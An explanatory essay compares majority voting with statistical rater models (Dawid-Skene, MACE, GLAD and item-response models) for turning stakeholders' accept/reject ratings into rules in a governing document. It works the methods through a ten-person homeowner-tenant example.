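# Modelling disagreement among raters or taking a majority vote: how to combine stakeholder input into a governing document

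## Ratings, majority votes and the documents they feed

A governing document sets rules for an organisation, a profession or a system. Clinical guidelines and city plans are examples, as is an AI constitution, the written principles that a developer uses to train and judge an AI model. Drafters often want the views of stakeholders, the people or groups whom the document will affect. One way to collect those views is to break the draft into statements, each proposing one rule or principle, and ask many people to accept, reject or score them. Anyone who gives such a judgement is a rater, whether a paid worker, an expert or a member of the public.

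Raters disagree, but the document can have only one text, so someone has to turn conflicting answers into a decision on each statement. The simplest way is to count votes. The alternative is to treat the pattern of disagreement as information and fit a statistical model to it. Much of the research on this choice comes from machine learning, where developers pay raters, called annotators, to label the text and images used to train models. The same problem arises there whenever two annotators label an item differently.

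### Ten stakeholders, three statements

Suppose ten stakeholders rate three draft statements, A, B and C, and can only accept or reject each one. Seven belong to one group and three to another, such as homeowners and tenants. All seven members of the larger group accept A, and all three members of the smaller group reject it. Five members of the larger group and two of the smaller group accept B. One member of the larger group and all three of the smaller group accept C.

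| Statement | Accept, group of seven | Accept, group of three | Total | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 7 of 10 | adopt |
| B | 5 | 2 | 7 of 10 | adopt |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 of 10 | drop |

These totals come from a rating matrix, a table with one row per rater and one column per statement. This one has ten rows, three columns and no empty cells. Real rating matrices usually have many empty cells, because few people will rate hundreds of statements.

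For each statement, a majority vote keeps the answer that most raters gave. A mean is the sum of the ratings divided by the number of raters, and it suits scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5. If accept is coded as 1 and reject as 0, the mean is the share of acceptances (0.7, 0.7 and 0.4). A soft label keeps the whole distribution of answers, which for statement A is 70% accept and 30% reject.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) groups majority votes and means together as "averaging", since both replace many answers with one. A soft label keeps the share of raters who gave each answer, so drafters can see that three people in ten objected to A, but not which three. A and B have the same vote, mean and soft label, even though the two groups disagree completely on A and a majority of each supports B.

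### Why raters disagree

A "reject" in the matrix can have several causes. The rater may have misread the statement or clicked the wrong button. The statement may be ambiguous, so that two people who want the same rule answer differently. For example, "inform patients promptly" could mean within the hour to a nurse and within the week to an administrator. Or the raters may understand the statement in the same way but want different rules because of their values or experience. All three causes look the same in the matrix. It makes sense to check the answer if there was an error and to rewrite the statement if it was ambiguous, but neither helps when the raters want different rules.

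Researchers classify the sources of disagreement in slightly different ways. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites an earlier scheme that lists unclear task descriptions, ambiguous text and differences between workers. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) mainly distinguishes random slips, which come from fatigue or inattention, from systematic disagreement, which recurs because its cause lies in the instructions or in a rater's stable habits. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers and identified five sources: error, ambiguity, subjectivity, impossibility and identity. Impossibility means that the item holds too little information for anyone to answer. Identity means that the wrong person answered, as when an AI system fills in a task meant to gather human preferences.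 For a draft rule, the item is a sentence, so ambiguity and impossibility are both reasons for the drafters to revisit the wording. Identity is a separate problem, since a survey of tenants doesn't serve its purpose if landlords fill it in.

Raters can lose pay when managers misdiagnose the cause of disagreement. Harvey and colleagues describe an earlier study of managers who treated all low-agreement answers as errors and rejected the work of many raters without paying them. Widespread disagreement was more likely a sign of unclear instructions or unanswerable items, and withholding pay fixes neither problem.

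The share of disagreement that is plain error depends heavily on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports on two datasets of human preferences between AI-written answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and an earlier analysis attributed fewer than 25% of those disagreements to pure error.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly. Four raters read 500 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false, or left it open. They could choose more than one label and had to explain each in one sentence. At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. An answer counted as valid if the rater who gave it still accepted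 it, even if it clashed with somebody else's. Otherwise it counted as evidence that the label was an error.

In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, raters stood by 88.57% of their own explanations, but 188 of the 500 items contained a mistake that a rater identified in their own work. Removing those mistakes raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Each item still had an average of 1.5 labels that at least one rater defended. The study deliberately used items that earlier raters had found contentious, so its error rate does not carry over to draft rules. The raters also read each other's explanations before judging their own, so the method cannot distinguish raters who changed their minds from raters who caught a slip.

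An easier check is to ask the same rater the same question again some weeks later. The statistical framework in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what a rater believes the right answer to be from how consistently the rater expresses that belief, and repeated answers help distinguish the two. If an answer changes, the change is probably noise. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported such a test, and nobody has settled how long to wait between the two rounds. Repetition also doesn't separate ambiguous wording from a difference in values, since the nurse who took "promptly" to mean within the hour will read it the same way next month.

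Harvey and colleagues suggest addressing subjective disagreement with better instructions and a more refined labelling scheme. That works when a team is free to define what it wants labelled, but less well for a governing document, because the drafters want to learn the raters' values and tighter instructions would amount to telling raters what to prefer.

### The case for majority voting

In *Democracy, deliberation, and voting*, List names two theorems as the best-known support for majority rule, one about finding the right answer and one about fair procedure.

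The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies to questions that have a correct answer, and it assumes that every rater has the same probability p of finding that answer and that raters make mistakes independently of one another. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single rater, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows.

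If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority of a panel of five is right about 68% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five raters are right, which are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%. A panel of 25 is right about 85% of the time and a panel of 101 about 98%. Owen, Grofman and Feld, who generalised the theorem, remark on how quickly accuracy rises with numbers. Similarly, you can learn much more about a coin's slight bias from a hundred tosses than from one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, if both answers are equally likely at the outset, no other way of combining the votes is more reliable under Condorcet's assumptions.

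By the same arithmetic, adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is usually wrong. If raters are right only 40% of the time, a panel of five is right about 32% of the time and a panel of 101 about 2%. Whether a majority vote improves accuracy therefore depends on whether the assumptions hold.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption of all jury theorems. Some draft statements meet it. Whether a rule on hand-washing would reduce infections has an answer that does not depend on who votes, but whether a document should put privacy ahead of openness may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) also accepts a standard that a society has built for itself, provided it existed before the vote and does not depend on how the vote goes. In politics, on this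 account, the question is often ambiguous. A rater asked to accept or reject a rule can take the question as "would this be best for everyone?" or "do I want this?", and a count of the answers mixes the two.

People answer differently depending on how a question is framed, even when the facts are the same. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the same material by answering either a factual question (does this outfit match the description?) or a question about rules (does it break a dress code that prohibits outfits fitting that description?). Participants were less likely to find a violation than to find the features that constituted one.

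A secret ballot stops raters from influencing one another, but their errors are still not independent if something else influences several of them at once, such as shared evidence, a shared language, a noisy room or a badly worded statement. Suppose that three statements in four are clearly worded and each rater judges those correctly 70% of the time, while the fourth is misleading and each rater judges it correctly only 30% of the time. Each rater is then right 60% of the time on average. If raters were 60% accurate on every statement and judged independently, the majority of a panel of 101 would be right about 98% of the time. Here it is right only about 75% of the time, because it is almost always right on the clear statements and almost always wrong on the misleading one, and adding more raters would barely help. This is an instance of a revised jury theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia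 of Philosophy entry, in which larger groups do better than smaller ones but their accuracy levels off below certainty.

Raters also differ in skill, so adding raters can make a majority vote less accurate. A rater who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a panel with two others who are each right 60% of the time, because the panel's majority is right only about 79% of the time. Statistical models can estimate each rater's reliability and weight the votes accordingly, but they still rely on Condorcet's assumption that there is a correct answer.

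The theorem about fair procedure needs no correct answer at all. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group that chooses between two options and asked which voting rules satisfy four conditions:

- The rule gives a definite result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats all voters alike, so that swapping two people's ballots changes nothing (anonymity).
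- It treats both options alike, so that reversing every vote reverses the result (neutrality).
- If the result is a tie, or already favours an option, and someone then switches towards that option, the option wins (positive responsiveness).

Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. By anonymity, only the number of votes on each side can matter. Suppose the votes are equal and the rule declares adoption. Neutrality requires that reversing every ballot produce rejection, but the reversal leaves the vote counts unchanged, so the result must also stay the same. Equal votes must therefore give a tie. By positive responsiveness, one switched vote then breaks the tie, and further switches in the same direction cannot undo the result.

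In a set of slides, Hansen (2009) shows how a voting rule can violate each of May's conditions. A rule that counts one person's vote twice violates anonymity. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority for one of the options violates neutrality. A rule that declares a tie unless everybody agrees violates positive responsiveness, since a vote of nine to one produces a tie just as a vote of five to five does.

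For a governing document, neutrality is the most debatable condition. It treats including a rule and leaving it out equally, but drafters may reasonably think that a rule binding other people should need more than a simple majority, much as a criminal court presumes innocence. In the running example, A and B each have seven votes, enough to pass a two-thirds threshold but not a three-quarters one. May's result also covers only two options. With three rival wordings of one rule, other methods such as plurality voting meet the conditions equally well, a criticism Hansen attributes to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Majorities on separate statements can also contradict one another, so a document assembled from them may be inconsistent.

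A simpler argument for counting votes is that anyone who has the ten answers can redo the count on paper in a minute. A statistical model involves choices (what to assume before seeing the data, how many groups to look for, what to do with empty cells) that a stakeholder on the losing side cannot check and cannot easily contest. People who must live under a document have some claim to see why their objection failed, and a count of seven to three is an explanation they can verify. The three dissenting answers can still be reported. Xu and colleagues point to courts, where the majority's ruling binds and the dissenting judges put their reasons on record for later cases to use.

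### What the count leaves out

The 68% figure also applies when a statement is neither correct nor incorrect and 60% of a large population simply supports it. If five people are drawn at random, the chance that at least three support the statement is about 68%. It therefore fails in about 32% of such panels, so whether it enters the document depends on who was drawn. With a panel of 101, the risk falls to about 2%. With 70% support, a panel of five still gets the population's view wrong about 16% of the time.

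A panel of five drawn at random from the ten stakeholders would adopt C, which the full group rejects, about 26% of the time. A panel of three would include nobody from the smaller group about 29% of the time. Real rating exercises are often less representative than random draws. Fleisig and colleagues note that crowdwork platforms often don't limit how many items one person may rate, so a dataset can reflect the views of its busiest raters.

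A majority vote also does not record how strongly each person feels. Majority rule leaves the fewest people on the losing side, and if everyone has the same amount at stake, it also produces the largest total benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice describes Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's proof that when stakes differ, the largest total comes from a weighted vote, in which each person's vote counts in proportion to what he or she stands to gain or lose.

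Applying that to the ten stakeholders changes the results for statements A and C if each member of the smaller group has three times as much at stake as each member of the larger one. A fails, with 7 units of weight in favour and 9 against, and C passes by 10 to 6. The result for C flips once the ratio of stakes per member exceeds five thirds, and the result for A flips once it exceeds seven thirds. B passes by 11 to 5, and would pass at any ratio. Ratios of this size are plausible for a rule that slightly inconveniences one group and makes the other lose its housing.

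Scores from 1 to 5 only partly measure how much is at stake for each rater. One person's 5 may be another's 4, and raters who learn that extreme scores carry more weight have a reason to exaggerate. Drafters then lose much of the information when they average the scores. Ten people who all choose 3 have the same mean as ten who split evenly between 1 and 5, although only the second group disagrees.

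The vote also conceals who dissents. In the example, the three raters' votes changed no outcome, because the group of seven alone would have decided every statement the same way: seven to none for A, five to two for B and six to one against C. Something similar happens in practice. Fleisig and colleagues cite a finding that labels produced by combining raters' answers agree disproportionately with white raters, and a review in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise. They trace part of the confusion to the word "bias". A rater far from the mean is biased in the statistical sense, which doesn't imply prejudice. If that rater belongs to the community a rule affects and knows more about it than the others do, the mean may reflect the other raters' prejudice.

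No threshold separates A from B. Lowering it to 40% lets all three statements pass, and raising it to 75% lets none pass. May's anonymity condition explains why A and B always get the same result. The ten entries in column A can be reordered to match column B, so any rule that treats raters alike and looks at one column at a time must treat the two statements alike. To tell them apart, drafters need to know which group each rater belongs to, or how each rater answered the other statements. The matrix already contains some of this information. The three people who reject A all accept C, and six of the seven who accept A reject C.

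## Models that estimate how reliable each rater is

A majority vote handles each statement separately and gives every rater the same weight. A reliability model uses all of a rater's answers to estimate how much weight that rater should get. The idea comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records, where clinicians may record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the true answer.

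Dawid and Skene's method estimates both the true answers and how often each clinician makes each kind of mistake, when neither is known. It starts with a guess at the true answers, compares each clinician's records with that guess to estimate their mistakes, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and then repeats the process with the improved guess.

### A hidden answer and an error table

The model assumes that every item has one true answer. That answer is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it and the model infers it from the ratings. Each rater has an error table, which statisticians call a confusion matrix. It has a row for each possible true answer and a column for each answer the rater might give. Each entry is the probability of the column's answer when the row's answer is true, so every row adds up to 1. An invented table for a lenient rater might look like this:

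| True answer | Rater accepts | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Statement should be adopted | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Statement should be dropped | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A single accuracy figure would not show that this rater's acceptances are weak evidence and their rejections much stronger evidence. The rater is only about 1.4 times as likely to accept a good statement as a bad one (0.95 divided by 0.70), but six times as likely to reject a bad statement as a good one (0.30 divided by 0.05).

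The estimation goes as follows:

1. Guess the true answer to each item. According to *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021), analysts usually take the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and fill in each rater's table by counting. Also work out what share of all items has each true answer.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each true answer to each item. Start from that answer's overall share, multiply by the matching entry from the table of every rater who judged the item, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
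4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities. An item that is 80% likely to be a good statement now counts as 0.8 of an item in the first row and 0.2 in the second. Stop when the numbers barely change.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation, or EM. Step 3 is the expectation and step 2 is the maximisation. Dawid and Skene describe it as slow but sure, although the solution it reaches can depend on the starting guess.

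*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the two assumptions behind the multiplication in step 3: each rater behaves the same way throughout, and raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Condorcet's theorem also assumes independence. If seven homeowners reject a rule for the same reason, the model still counts their votes as seven independent pieces of evidence.

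When a rater has answered only a few items, EM often estimates their error rates at exactly 0 or 1. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* points to examples in Dawid and Skene's paper. If an error rate is set to 0, one answer from that rater can rule out a possibility that everyone else supports. Bayesian versions avoid this by starting from a prior, which works like adding a few imaginary answers to each rater's record. Combining the prior with the real answers gives a posterior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities.

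Researchers still use the model, often with machines as the raters. In *BayesPath* (2026), an AI system looks at each microscope slide several times and names the tissue. Without being given any correct labels, EM recovers the system's main confusions, such as mistaking heart for muscle. The assumption of a single true answer is safe here because each slide comes from one organ.

### How much one vote weighs

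The arithmetic is easier if each rater has a single accuracy, p, whichever answer is true, and if adoption and rejection are equally likely at the outset (a uniform prior). An "accept" then multiplies the odds in favour of the statement by p / (1 − p), and a "reject" divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each rater's vote has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), known as the log-odds.

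A rater with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20. Two raters with an accuracy of 0.6 have weights of 0.41 each, or 0.81 together. If the first accepts a statement and the other two reject it, the balance is 1.39 in favour. This means odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8, that the statement is right, although a majority vote would drop it. Adding the two weaker raters makes a majority vote less accurate than the best rater alone, but it doesn't reduce accuracy with these weights, because the best rater always outweighs the other two.

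An accuracy of 0.5 gives a weight of zero, and anything lower gives a negative weight. A rater with an estimated accuracy of 0.2 gets a weight of −1.39, so that person's "agree" counts as much toward "disagree" as a "disagree" from a rater with an accuracy of 0.8. This makes sense for a clinician who has swapped two codes on a form, because answers that are nearly always wrong are as informative as answers that are nearly always right. It makes much less sense for a stakeholder who dislikes most rules other people like.

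### Guessing and difficulty

Two later models change which errors the error table can represent. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) addresses paid online workers who click anything to finish quickly. In its model, MACE, a rater on each item either tries, and always gives the true answer, or guesses from a personal habit unrelated to the item, such as always picking the first option. The model estimates each rater's habit and how often that rater tries.

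MACE assumes that raters who try are always right. Hovy and colleagues admit that this is a simplification, but accept it because it leaves fewer quantities to estimate. Unfortunately, in a consultation this means the model must treat a sincere answer that differs from the inferred truth as a guess. MACE does rule out negative weights, because it also assumes that guesses are unrelated to the truth. An answer can therefore never become less likely when it is true, so at worst a dissenter's answers get no weight.

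*Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) introduced GLAD, a model for labelling images that accounts for each item's difficulty as well as each rater's ability. The log-odds that a rater is correct equal the rater's ability multiplied by the item's easiness. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 62% of the time when the easiness is 0.25. A rater's vote therefore carries less weight on harder items.

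GLAD allows a rater's ability to be negative, meaning that the rater tends to give the wrong answer. When Whitehill and colleagues added simulated raters of this kind, the model detected them and reversed their labels. Its accuracy held up, while the accuracy of majority vote fell sharply. They present this as a strength, and for image labels it is. They also note that an analyst who expects few hostile raters can choose a prior that makes negative ability very unlikely.

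In one of their simulations, fifty raters labelled 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% wrong, Dawid and Skene's model 8.4% and the majority vote 11.2%. The simulation probably had 25 bad raters for each good one. The paper gives the opposite ratio, but a majority vote among fifty mostly good raters would almost never be wrong. The gain was smaller on real photographs. Twenty online workers judged whether smiles in 160 pictures showed enjoyment or politeness, and GLAD matched certified experts on 78% of the pictures, against 72% for the majority vote.

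### Tests against known answers

In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018), Paun, Carpenter and colleagues ran six models on four language datasets and compared the results with expert answers. In three of the datasets, online workers judged which sense a word had, which of two events came first, or whether one sentence followed from another. The fourth came from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players decide, among other things, whether a phrase introduces something new or refers to something already mentioned.

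The table gives the share of items on which each method matched the experts. The pooled model assumes that all raters share one error table. The hierarchical model gives each rater a separate error table but pulls it towards the average of all raters, which helps when a rater has answered only a few items.

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Majority vote | Pooled | Dawid and Skene | Hierarchical | MACE |
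|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 177 | 34 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Order of events | 462 | 76 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Sentence pairs | 800 | 164 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Phrase Detectives | 5,892 | 294 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Modelling rater reliability made no difference to accuracy on two datasets. In the word-sense data, almost every rater was right more than 95% of the time, so there was little to correct. The gain was largest on Phrase Detectives, where Dawid and Skene's model cut the error rate from the majority vote's 12% to 6%. Players' ability varied most in that dataset, and some players later confessed to spamming.

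Modelling differences between raters helped more than modelling differences in item difficulty. On the sentence pairs, a model that included item difficulty but treated all raters alike scored 0.89, slightly below the majority vote. Paun and colleagues could not fit the models that include item difficulty to the Phrase Detectives data, because each item had too few answers. Large public consultations are likely to have the same problem, because most people rate only a small share of the statements.

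The hierarchical model, which did poorly on Phrase Detectives, assumes a single population of raters spread around one average, but the game had a handful of very good players and many much weaker ones. Paun and colleagues suggest a prior with more than one peak for such data. A consultation of homeowners and tenants may also have two populations, though skill is probably not what separates them.

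Error tables can also identify careless raters whom an accuracy score would miss. One confessed spammer in the game labelled nearly every phrase as new. Usually more than 60% of phrases in such texts are new, so this strategy scores fairly well. But the rows of the spammer's table are nearly identical, so the answers barely favour one possibility over another in step 3. A stakeholder who accepts every statement without reading it would likewise have almost no influence.

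All these results concern questions that experts could answer. They are good evidence that reliability models find correct answers, but there is no comparable test for a rule about whose interests should come first.

### The models applied to the ten stakeholders

The majority vote adopts A and B and drops C. Suppose that the one member of the larger group who accepts C also accepts B. Taking the majority's answers as the first guess, and adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each person's record to avoid accuracies of 0 and 1, gives these estimates:

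| Raters | Answers to A, B and C | Match the majority | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the larger group | accept, accept, reject | 3 of 3 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| One of the larger group | accept, accept, accept | 2 of 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Two of the larger group | accept, reject, reject | 2 of 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Two of the smaller group | reject, accept, accept | 1 of 3 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
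| One of the smaller group | reject, reject, accept | 0 of 3 | 0.2 | −1.39 |

Every member of the smaller group now has a negative weight. The seven acceptances of A give odds of 864 to 1 in its favour. The three rejections should reduce those odds but instead multiply them by nine, to 7,776 to 1. If the same three people had accepted A and the weights had stayed the same, the odds would have fallen to 96 to 1.

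Unlike a majority vote, the reliability model distinguishes A from B, but it ranks A higher. The odds in favour of B are only about 303 to 1, even though most members of both groups accept it. The odds against C are 3,456 to 1. Another round of estimation hardly changes these figures, because the probabilities for all three statements are already close to 0 or 1. This is a problem because analysts often use a model's uncertainty to find items that need a second look, so they would check A last even though it divides the groups completely.

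Three answers are too few to estimate a person's accuracy, but more statements would not necessarily help. Somebody who sides against the majority on 80 of 100 statements would still have an estimated accuracy of about 0.2. If the groups differed on only ten of 100 statements, the smaller group's weights would stay positive, and its members would be outvoted on those ten.

The same ten sets of answers also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the true answers are to drop A and B and adopt C. The person who rejected A and B and accepted C then has an estimated accuracy of 0.8, the other two members of the smaller group have 0.6, and the larger group has between 0.2 and 0.4. This solution fits all thirty answers exactly as well as the first. Paun and colleagues call this label switching and resolve it with a small sample of expert answers, covering about five items per category. A consultation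 about values has no such sample. The model's estimates match the seven's answers only because the analyst started from the majority vote or chose a prior under which most raters are usually right.

### Is disagreement noise or signal?

The main objection to these models is that they assume each item has one hidden true label. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, explain that a model with this assumption has to attribute disagreement to unreliable raters, even if the item is ambiguous. The research they survey, often called perspectivist, tries to keep different judgements instead of merging them. Some of it still assumes there are true answers but allows more than one per item, as in NUTMEG, which infers separate answers for demographic groups.

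Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that suppressing dissent does damage even when a question has a correct answer. They imagine an evaluator who notices a privacy risk in an AI system's output because she knows of other datasets that somebody could combine with it. Her colleagues don't know of those datasets, so they see no risk and outvote her. Even if she were wrong, the disagreement would be a reason to be less confident in the group's verdict, and a dataset that records only the winning answer omits that evidence.

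A reliability model only partly addresses this. It can choose an expert's answer over the majority's, as in the 0.9 against 0.6 example, and in their simulations Whitehill and colleagues found many images on which GLAD correctly chose the minority answer. But without known answers, the model estimates expertise mainly from agreement with other raters on other items. The privacy specialist gains influence if she agrees with her colleagues about everything else, but if she regularly sees risks that they miss, the model will probably rate her as the least reliable of the group.

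One reason to filter answers is that some are worthless. Workers paid by the item have a reason to rush, and Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Raters in the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues also recognised many of their own answers as mistakes. Keeping every answer would treat such mistakes as real opinions. A majority vote doesn't solve this, because it gives a random click the same weight as a considered answer. On three datasets, the version of MACE with priors produced estimates of each rater's reliability that correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the rater's true accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for simple agreement with other raters.

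Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that not every minority view deserves to be kept. They also warn against assuming that anyone from a marginalised group has the relevant insight, because they think this insight comes from working through the group's situation with others. They suggest asking raters for reasons, so that a judgement can be given less weight if it rests on a fallacy and more if several people reach it through different reasoning. The weights then depend on what people argue rather than on how often they side with the majority. This takes far more work than fitting a model to a table of ratings.

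Defenders of reliability models are right that they are a sensible tool for the factual questions in a consultation, such as whether a hand-washing rule would reduce infections, whether two draft rules contradict each other or whether a clause covers a particular case. This is particularly true if the drafters include some questions with known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies such a model to two AI classifiers, using 400 human-checked labels to set the starting error tables.

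The critics are right about questions of preference and value, such as how much inconvenience homeowners should accept for the sake of tenants, because these questions have no hidden answer for the model to find. The model's estimate of a rater's accuracy then measures how close the rater is to the majority. That closeness reflects the rater's position, which item-response models measure without treating it as error.

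Drafters still need to remove careless answers to questions of value, but they shouldn't use disagreement with other stakeholders as the test. Instead, they can repeat a few statements later in the survey, include a factual question that anyone who read the draft could answer, or look for people who gave the same response to everything. These checks also need care, since a person may have a good reason to reject every statement in a draft.

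Many statements mix a factual question with a question about what the rule should be. "Landlords must give 60 days' notice, because shorter notice makes people homeless" contains a claim about causes and a rule about who should bear a burden. A tenant who rejects it may doubt the claim or want 90 days' notice. If drafters ask about the two parts separately, they can weight the answers about homelessness by each rater's reliability and count the answers about the notice period equally.

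## Item-response models for raters and statements

An item-response model describes each rater by a position on a scale instead of an accuracy score, so a rater who keeps disagreeing with the majority gets a different position rather than a lower score.

Item-response theory comes from educational testing, where it models a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly. That chance depends on the pupil's ability, how hard the question is and how well it separates strong pupils from weak ones. Questions of opinion have no correct answer, so analysts replace ability with a person's position on a scale. In a housing consultation, homeowners might cluster at one end of the scale and tenants at the other.

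### The formula

The model gives the chance that a rater accepts a statement:

P(accept) = logistic(a × position + d)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns any number s into a probability. It gives 50% when s is 0, 88% when s is 2 and 12% when s is −2. The number d is the statement's general appeal, and raising it makes everyone more likely to accept. The number a is the statement's discrimination, which measures how sharply acceptance changes with position. Raters with higher positions are more likely to accept if a is positive and less likely to if it is negative. If a is close to zero, position hardly matters. Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, prefer the names "polarity" for a and "popularity" for d, which suit votes better than the exam terms "discrimination" and "difficulty".

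Suppose that seven raters have a position of +1 and three have a position of −1, like the two groups in the ten-person example. These values of a and d roughly reproduce the votes:

| Statement | a | d | Chance of accepting at +1 | Chance of accepting at −1 | Expected acceptances | Actual acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.5 | 95% | 12% | 7.0 | 7 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 71% | 67% | 7.0 | 7 |
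| C | −2.0 | 0.2 | 14% | 90% | 3.7 | 4 |

For A, a rater at +1 has 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, and the logistic of 3 is 95%. A rater at −1 has −2.5 + 0.5 = −2, which gives 12%.

A and B have the same expected vote but very different discriminations. The chances for B match the real votes of five of seven (71%) and two of three (67%). The chances for A are less extreme than the real votes of seven of seven and none of three, but these values would still produce a perfect split about 49% of the time.

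An examiner would keep items with high discrimination and drop those with low discrimination, because answers to the latter reveal almost nothing about the people who gave them. Drafters looking for common ground instead want statements with high appeal and low discrimination. Community Notes, the system that adds readers' corrections to posts on X, uses a related model for this purpose.

However, a statement with low discrimination may still be controversial. The model treats B's three rejections as chance, because people at both positions accept it about 70% of the time. But the two homeowners and one tenant who rejected it may have something else in common. If all three look after a disabled relative and B would make that harder, B divides people as sharply as A does, but over something this scale doesn't measure.

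### Finding the positions

Analysts don't have to specify which group each rater belongs to, because the model can estimate it from the answers. Suppose everyone is at either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Someone at +1 is eight times as likely to accept A as someone at −1, so accepting A gives odds of 8 to 1 that the rater is at +1. Rejecting A gives odds of about 19 to 1 that the rater is at −1. Accepting B changes the odds to only 1.06 to 1. In a real analysis, a and d are also unknown, so the software estimates them together with the positions.

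The direction of the scale is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every position and every discrimination leaves each product of the two, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. Analysts usually choose the direction by convention, for example by placing a well-known homeowner on the positive side. Unlike label switching in a reliability model, this reversal only changes which end of the scale is positive.

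The size of the scale is also arbitrary, because doubling every position and halving every discrimination leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Priors set the scale's size. Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020), in *Text-Based Ideal Points*, describe the usual Bayesian version, which gives positions, discriminations and appeals a standard normal prior. This prior is a bell curve centred on 0, with about two thirds of its probability between −1 and +1.

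Priors also let the model estimate the positions of raters who answer few statements. Suppose the analyst knows that seven people in ten are at +1, and a rater accepts B and then leaves. That one answer raises the estimated chance that the rater is at +1 only from 70% to 71%. With partial pooling, as statisticians call this approach, the estimate depends less on the population and more on the rater's own answers as the rater answers more statements.

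Partial pooling makes sparse data usable, but it can hide the views of minority members who answer few statements. If the rater who left is a tenant, the model still predicts a 71% chance that they accept A, even though all three tenants who voted on A rejected it. Analysts can avoid this by recording who is a tenant and pooling tenants with other tenants.

### What ten raters can show

A Bayesian item-response model produces a posterior for every rater's position and every statement's discrimination and appeal. Software often draws thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the answers and the priors, and analysts calculate what they need from these draws. For example, they can estimate the probability that most people at position −1 would accept a statement if many more of them voted.

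If the drafters know that seven raters are at +1 and three at −1, and they use standard normal priors for a and d, the chance that most people at −1 would accept the statement is about 8% for A and 68% for B. These probabilities are more useful than a count of seven to three, but the drafters still have to decide how much support a rule needs.

With only ten raters, the results depend heavily on the prior. Without one, the discrimination that best fits the perfect split on A would be infinite. With the standard normal prior, the most probable values of a and d imply that 87% of people at +1 and 22% of people at −1 accept A. If 100 raters split the same way, 70 to 30, the figures would be 97% and 5%, which is closer to how people actually answered.

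Ten raters are also too few to estimate B's discrimination precisely. Its most probable value is about 0.14, but a 95% range runs from roughly −1.0 to 1.3. If a statement had a discrimination of 1.3 and an appeal of 0.5, 86% of people at +1 would agree with it but only 31% of people at −1 would, so it would hardly be common ground. With 100 raters in the same proportions, the range would narrow to about −0.3 to 0.6.

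### Lawmakers' votes

Political scientists have used item-response models for decades to study roll-call votes, the recorded votes of individual lawmakers, with lawmakers in place of raters and bills in place of statements. A lawmaker's position is called an ideal point. Each bill has a cut point at −d/a, the position at which a lawmaker is equally likely to vote yes or no. The cut point for statement A is −0.2, which separates the two groups, while the cut point for B is −8, far outside the range of the raters' positions.

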